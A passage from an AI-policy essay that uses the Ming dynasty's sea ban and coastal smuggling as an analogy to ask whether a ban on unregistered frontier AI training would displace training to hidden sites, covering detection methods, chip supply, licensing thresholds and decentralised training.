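Nobody can connect a 140-megawatt site without the electricity company knowing, and satellite pictures show the substation and the cooling equipment. Other heavy users, such as cryptocurrency mines, show the same signs, so an authority would have to check its list of declared AI sites and visit any undeclared sites whose power use it couldn't account for. A 0.4-megawatt site is no more conspicuous than a large supermarket, and there would be far too many candidates to visit.

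People are a better source of evidence about smaller sites. If each of n workers independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent for 10 workers, 63 per cent for 100 and over 99 per cent for 500. Frontier companies employ hundreds of technical staff. Electricians, suppliers and former employees may also notice something.

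Colleagues don't decide independently whether to report unregistered training. They share an employer and, if the government runs the project, a fear of the government. The Ming rewarded informers and punished neighbours who kept quiet, yet whole districts in Fujian lived off smuggling. Rewards work badly when informers have to report to an official involved in the trade, or go on living among people whom the report would harm. CNAS's proposal to pay whistleblowers would work best if they could also report to someone abroad and had somewhere safe to go.

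The next step after a tip, suspicious power data or a discovery of missing chips is to send inspectors. An operator can stop a training run in a second, but removing 2,400 H100s means moving about 300 servers that weigh some 130 kilograms each. Inspectors who arrive within hours will probably still find the servers, but those who have to wait three weeks for a visa may not.

Registries, power data, whistleblowers and inspections would each miss different sites, so an authority would do best to combine them. If four methods each found 30 per cent of hidden sites and failed independently, together they would find 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). But a hostile government could make them all fail at once by falsifying the registry, guarding the power data, threatening the workers and refusing the inspectors.

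The authority also has to find a site before the training run ends. A cluster of 300 H100s would take about three months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a registry that owners updated once a year might reveal the missing chips too late. The inquiry into Megaspeed took far longer than three months.

### Which gaps are technical and which are political

At known sites, the remaining problems are mostly technical and look like ordinary engineering. Nobody has tested the power detector on a real data centre or shown that it can distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one, and chips need protection against owners who tamper with their readings. Researchers could settle much of this with an external meter and access to a few large facilities, which governments would have to arrange.

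Small undeclared sites are harder to detect, and the problem gets worse as training methods improve. If the threshold has to fall by a factor of three each year, so does the size of the site that inspectors must be able to find. Inspectors can't identify a few dozen chips from a power bill, and informers are less likely when a project needs only a handful of people. Good production records would help inspectors track new chips, but not those already missing.

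The means to detect large undeclared sites already exist, but what an authority finds depends on what governments allow it to do. A site with 100,000 chips has a power connection, a building visible from space and hundreds of people who know about it. It would be hard to hide from its own government, though that government could protect it from discovery by foreign inspectors. Somebody would also have to act on what the authority found. The American experience with chips suggests this may not always happen, because an agency with a small enforcement budget will leave many leads unexamined, however good the tracking.

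Whether premise 4 is true therefore depends on the size of the runs that the ban forbids and on whether governments support the ban. The premise is false for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in countries that want the ban to work and will pay for enforcement. It is plausible for runs near 10²⁴ FLOP, and will become more plausible each year if training methods keep improving. Where a government shelters the training, the gap could be as wide as any on the Ming coast, and better detectors would do little to close it.

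## Which features of the Ming case carry over to AI compute

Premise 5 is that no difference between the Ming coast and AI compute invalidates the inference from one to the other. Most differences are irrelevant. The premise fails only if a difference affects whatever caused smugglers to take over trade under the sea ban.

### When a comparison supports a prediction

Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with the argument that simple organisms might live on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But freezing temperatures hinder life, so this added resemblance makes the argument weaker for present-day Mars than for ancient Mars.

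The philosopher Paul Bartha instead proposed two conditions for a plausible argument by analogy. The features the cases share must be clearly connected to the outcome in the known case. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch takes a similar view of analogies used for prediction, as distinct from those that only supply concepts. On his view, a prediction is justified if the differences between the cases are causally irrelevant to the outcome.

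Even a sound analogy may show only that an idea is plausible enough to investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of plausibility from a degree of probability, and says it is hard to convert one into the other.

Writers on AI policy often use historical comparisons. *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors for AI, discusses how such comparisons shape both innovation and debate about it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of these works object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that many of the comparisons don't depend on close similarity, because they provide concepts, warn against past mistakes or make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defence doesn't cover the displacement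 argument, because that argument uses what happened under the Ming ban to predict what would happen under a compute ban.

The main causes of smuggling on the Ming coast were high profits, the lack of a legal way to trade, easy concealment, complicit officials and havens in Japan. A difference between the Ming ban and a ban on unregistered AI training compute matters if it changes one of these conditions.

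### Suppliers, enforcers and havens

The Ming could not control shipbuilding at the source when a whole port such as Yuegang was building ships, but very few companies make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

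The small number of chip suppliers is a strong reason to expect less displacement than on the Ming coast, but only for chips not yet made. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million existing chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Control of future production also depends on China, because Huawei can supply Chinese developers without TSMC's help.

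The Ming court usually wanted the sea ban, but its coastal officials often did not. With AI, national governments themselves may be reluctant. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that American and Chinese lawmakers both seem to have retreated from ambitious rules on large-scale AI, because each country fears falling behind the other. The Ming court could send Zhu Wan to overrule the officials of two provinces, but nobody has similar authority over a national government that protects its own AI developers.

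Companies that sell chips may also prefer not to look closely at their customers, because a diverted chip earns its maker as much as any other. In November 2026, 15 specialists in national security and AI policy wrote to the Justice Department, asking it to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips to China. The letter does not prove that Nvidia did so. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

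Rivalry could make enforcement stricter if the rivals inspected each other. A Ming garrison officer who found a smuggler could take a share of the profit. An American inspector who found a secret Chinese project would have a strong reason to report it, as would a Chinese inspector in the United States. But it would be difficult to get both countries to admit inspectors. One study in Hatz's review contrasts the Baruch Plan of 1946 with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The treaty succeeded once both superpowers wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

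Foreign havens could matter more or less than they did for the Ming, depending on who joins the ban. Wang Zhi needed a harbour in Japan and local lords willing to tolerate him, while a haven for frontier training needs a large power supply and tens of thousands of imported chips. In the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent. If both enforced a ban, all other countries together would start with about a tenth of the total, but if either stayed out, it would be the largest haven.

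Smaller havens have some advantages the Goto islands lacked. A developer can rent chips abroad without leaving home, and host countries often welcome the business. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, describes Megaspeed as the kind of fast-growing start-up Singapore has been keen to attract. Chips can also be supplied from inside the country that wrote the rules. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

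### Demand, visibility and the cost of evasion

Demand for frontier AI is at least as strong as the demand for silk was, but it is harder to satisfy in secret. A buyer in Manila or Kyushu could not tell smuggled silk from any other silk, and had no reason to care. A company that trained a forbidden model would have to offer it to customers to recover its costs, and the model's abilities could reveal the illegal training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes testing AI models for improvements that their developers can't explain. These tests would not prove a violation, and they would be useless against a model that stayed secret, as a government's model for cyberattacks or weapons research could. The need to sell a forbidden model openly would therefore reduce evasion by companies much more than evasion by states.

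A ban would also drive away investors and many staff. Scher, the draft agreement's lead author, guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If training fell as much, and all the remaining training was illegal, L would be far below the 0.5 that premise 3 requires. The figure, which Scher calls speculative, assumes people believe the authorities will enforce the law.

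Small-scale evasion is less rewarding for AI developers than it was for smugglers, because a large run on a few chips can take years. Suppose a run would take T years if it began today, and better methods cut the compute it needs by a factor of three each year, the estimate used earlier. A developer who waits t years before starting has the model after

t + T × 3⁻ᵗ years.

A developer who wants the model as soon as possible should never start a run that would take more than 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months, because waiting for better methods would produce the model sooner. In 11 months, 300 H100s can perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2,400 can perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵. This limit on run length works against displacement of the largest runs but does little to protect a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. If research restrictions stopped methods from improving, waiting would gain nothing and slow runs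 would become worthwhile again.

A large data centre is much more conspicuous than a junk among fishing boats, which should make displacement harder. But visibility was not the main problem on the Ming coast before 1547, since officials had long tolerated the smuggling at Shuangyu. Easier detection would help enforce a compute ban only if the authorities were willing to act on what they found.

Evasion also takes fewer resources over time, which was far less true under the Ming. Smuggling spread in the sixteenth century because Japanese silver raised the profits, but a voyage still needed a ship and a crew. In AI, the equipment needed for a given result keeps shrinking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If training methods also improve threefold each year, the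 power needed for a given result falls by a factor of 4.8 annually. The table starts with the 140 megawatts that 100,000 H100s use.

| Years from the start | Power needed if only methods improve | Power needed if methods and chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 megawatts | 140 megawatts |
| 1 | 47 megawatts | 29 megawatts |
| 2 | 16 megawatts | 6 megawatts |
| 3 | 5 megawatts | 1.3 megawatts |

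Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite searches reliable for data centres above about 10 megawatts. One automated search they cite found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. On these trends, a project that satellites can easily find today would go undetected in two or three years. The second column assumes that hidden developers can still get new chips, which effective chip tracking would prevent.

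This trend is the best support for the displacement argument, and it makes the Ming comparison too optimistic about enforcement over the long run. It also explains why some people fear a long-term ban. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes commentators who expect that an indefinite ban would need a worldwide police state. The essay itself argues that regulation can stop one technology without such measures. That is easier to believe while dangerous training needs a power station than when it needs a single rack of chips.

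### One voyage and one model

The harm from smuggling on the Ming coast grew roughly with the number of voyages and raids, and one junk that slipped past a patrol did not endanger the empire. A single sufficiently dangerous AI model might cause severe harm on its own, and in that case the test that multiplies L by k is a poor guide. This difference makes even a small amount of displacement more serious, but it doesn't make displacement more likely.

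Even when harm does grow with volume, copying can make a partly effective ban less useful. A smuggler could sell a bale of silk only once, but a developer can copy a finished model's parameters at almost no cost, so one hidden run could supply thousands of users. Hatz notes that comparisons between chips and uranium have a similar limit, because nothing in the nuclear case corresponds to releasing a trained model. A ban that stopped 99 of 100 runs might therefore prevent much less than 99 per cent of the harm.

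### Licences and flat prohibitions

The sea ban left private merchants no lawful way to sail abroad. A ban on unregistered training would still allow registered training, so its closest Ming counterpart is the licensing of voyages from Yuegang after 1567. Those licences drew many smugglers into lawful trade, but they didn't cover voyages to Japan, where smuggling continued. This suggests that AI developers who expect approval would mostly register, and that evasion would come mainly from those who want to train something the authority won't approve.

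Several proposals would license or monitor medium-sized training runs and prohibit larger ones. The prohibition resembles the original sea ban, because no approval is possible above the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the proposals' thresholds, including those in *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Prohibition above |
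|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None specified | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

These prohibitions would give developers very different reasons to evade them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) implies that the largest models of late 2025 took roughly 10²⁶ FLOP or a few times more. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would have let developers continue at that scale with a licence, while one of 10²⁴ FLOP would have limited them to about a hundredth of that compute or less. Frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, so even the higher ceiling may soon prohibit the training runs leading companies want to do next.

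The obvious reply is that a licence can be a ban in disguise. If the authority charges too much or refuses nearly everyone, developers will treat it as a prohibition. The earlier model of the evader's choice makes this more exact. Suppose a licensed run is worth W, the authority approves a share q of applications, and applying costs a. The lawful alternative, A, is then worth

A = q × W − a.

In the earlier example, evasion was worth 30 and a licence 60. If applying is free, it is better than evading only if the authority approves more than half of applications. If applying costs 10, the authority has to approve more than two-thirds. This assumes that a developer can't apply first and evade after a refusal. The authority could discourage that by watching the developers it refuses, but this would also give developers who expect a refusal a reason not to apply.

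The Ming record supports the reply. The licences that Guangzhou's officials offered before 1567 were apparently so expensive that captains sailed to Malacca without them. The Yuegang licences did better, partly because the government kept raising the quota.

AI licences would probably have to become stricter over time. If training methods improve, the authority has to lower its compute thresholds to keep the same limit on capability, so developers would have fewer lawful options each year. A licensing system that began like Yuegang's could come to resemble the sea ban even if its purpose stayed the same.

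The choice between a licence and a prohibition also affects what a hidden project can achieve. Suppose a secret project has a twentieth of the computing power of the leading lawful developers. If a licence lets them continue, the project will probably lag behind them, and defenders would have better models than it does. If everyone else has stopped, the same project could eventually lead the world. A flat prohibition therefore makes secrecy more attractive, both by removing the lawful route and by holding back the competition.

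Premise 5 is false for a system that approves most applications, because such a system gives developers a lawful option, and merchants under the sea ban had nothing comparable. This difference disappears if the ban is a flat prohibition with a compute limit far below what developers now use. The main reason to doubt the prediction is then the concentration of chipmaking, which is a much weaker reason if the governments that control the chip supply are unwilling to enforce the ban.

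### Who would do the hidden training

According to the argument, frontier training would move to actors whom nobody monitors. The possible actors differ greatly in what they would need to do this training, and in whether they are actually unmonitored.

States outside the agreement could train AI without hiding from their own police, but they would need chips, power, skilled staff and the ability to withstand sanctions. Their data centres could be as visible as any others, so foreign governments would often know about the training but be unable to stop it peacefully. The ban would then displace training to places it does not cover, where the training would be unregulated.

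A state that had signed the agreement would have to work in secret. It would need to keep perhaps 100,000 chips out of the registry, hide their power supply and heat, and prevent hundreds of people from talking. Power may be the easier part for a military. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate enough electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of this size would be difficult to hide but cannot rule one out, and Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for verification. Here too, the government that ordered the work would be monitoring it, but it might not take safety seriously under such pressure.

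Companies that relocated would need a host government willing to defy the coalition, export approvals or smuggled chips, and staff prepared to move or break the law at home. Scher describes established AI developers as highly competent but generally law-abiding. They also have offices, customers and shareholders in countries that would enforce a ban. The merchants who joined Wang Zhi had less to lose, because the sea ban had already made them criminals. A new company with a foreign sponsor seems more likely to evade the ban than a leading developer, though it would have to build up the expertise and computing power that the leading developer already has.

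Small groups come closest to going unmonitored. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that could let communities train a model over the internet with no central point of control. Each computer trains alone for a while, then exchanges a compressed summary of what it has learned. Epoch AI reports that training for up to 500 steps between exchanges cuts data traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of participants. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

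The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Templar, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in late 2025. It could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days, which would break Scher and colleagues' prohibition, but it would need three and a half years to reach 10²⁶. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was nearly three times as fast at its peak and could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The compute behind the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to match frontier developers this decade.

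A ban would make that growth harder, because a network that relies on thousands of volunteers has to advertise. People willing to lend a computer to a lawful project might not lend it to an illegal one, and investigators could also volunteer. A smaller network of trusted members could avoid these problems but would have less computing power.

Small groups might do more damage through research than through training. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A group with such a small cluster could not train a frontier model, but it could discover a method that lets somebody else train one with fewer chips.

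At present, the actors best able to do frontier training in secret are states and the companies they protect. The groups nobody watches have far less compute than they would need. The displacement argument's conclusion assumes actors as capable as the states and protected companies but as little watched as these groups, which becomes more realistic as the cost of training a dangerous model falls.

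### Whether acting early makes a difference

Hongwu's 1371 ban outlawed an established trade, yet smuggling stayed fairly rare for two generations. The great raids came in the 1550s, after a crackdown on illegal trade that officials had tolerated for about a century. The Ming case is therefore stronger evidence against suddenly enforcing a long-neglected ban than against enforcing one from the start.

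Frontier training today is a large lawful business with no known illegal counterpart, so a ban enforced from its first day would be closer to the Ming ban in 1371 than in 1550. However, the dealers and front companies that move restricted chips are already an important part of an illegal industry, and they would be available to anyone who wanted to evade a ban on training.

Delay would make enforcement harder in ways the Ming did not face. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip into a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. Each year without tracking adds to the hidden stock. For now, a secret project needs both chips and human experts. Scher expects that once AI systems can do the research themselves, it will need only the chips, so fewer people might report it. Scher and colleagues add that the supply chain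 may become less concentrated the longer governments wait.

Acting too early is also risky, because a government can't enforce a ban if it can't yet check for violations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would require building and installing special hardware. A ban announced before the hardware is in place would give evaders time to learn how to get around it, as bootleggers did in the first years of Prohibition.

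Governments could reduce both risks by tracking chips and registering large sites before they prohibit any training. Owners have little reason to hide chips from a registry that barely burdens them. If they expected the registry to lead to confiscation, they might stockpile chips outside it, and setting it up early would help less.

The raid on Shuangyu scattered the smugglers without disarming them. Suddenly closing a large data centre without securing its chips could similarly scatter the hardware to smaller sites that are harder to find. If a state were protecting those sites, any violence might come from the enforcers, since the draft agreement allows military force.

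### What one chosen case can support

A sceptic may say that none of this matters, because anyone can find a ban that failed. The objection is sound as far as forecasting goes. A piece of evidence changes the odds of a claim according to the rule

new odds = old odds × (chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of finding it if the claim is false).

Finding the Ming case barely changes the odds that bans usually displace what they forbid. History contains so many bans that a determined researcher would almost certainly find a spectacular failure whether or not that claim is true. A case chosen at random, or a full count of similar bans, would tell us much more.

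People can also draw opposite conclusions from the Ming case. Human Progress, for example, treats the sea ban as a successful suppression. Comparisons of AI with nuclear history have related problems. Hatz cites warnings that such studies rest on a single case, that the historical record may be biased, and that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

The Ming coast is only one case for estimating how often bans fail, but it offers many comparisons for studying how this ban failed, such as those between prefectures and between the routes to Southeast Asia and Japan. These comparisons make it possible to separate the effects of profit, enforcement and lawful alternatives. Because they all come from one state and one kind of trade, they can't show how strong the same effects would be in computing.

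*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses history in a similarly limited way. It describes cases in which oil and tobacco companies misrepresented important data, but states that AI companies need not have the same motives or follow the same course. Lawmakers can learn from these cases to check whether companies are disclosing what they know.

The Ming case suggests three questions for anyone designing a ban that a forecast based only on chip counts would miss, though the answers have to come from evidence about AI. The first is which profitable activities the licences exclude, since evasion is likely to concentrate there. The second is whether the people who would notice a violation gain anything by keeping quiet, and the third is how long the rule will exist before anyone enforces it.
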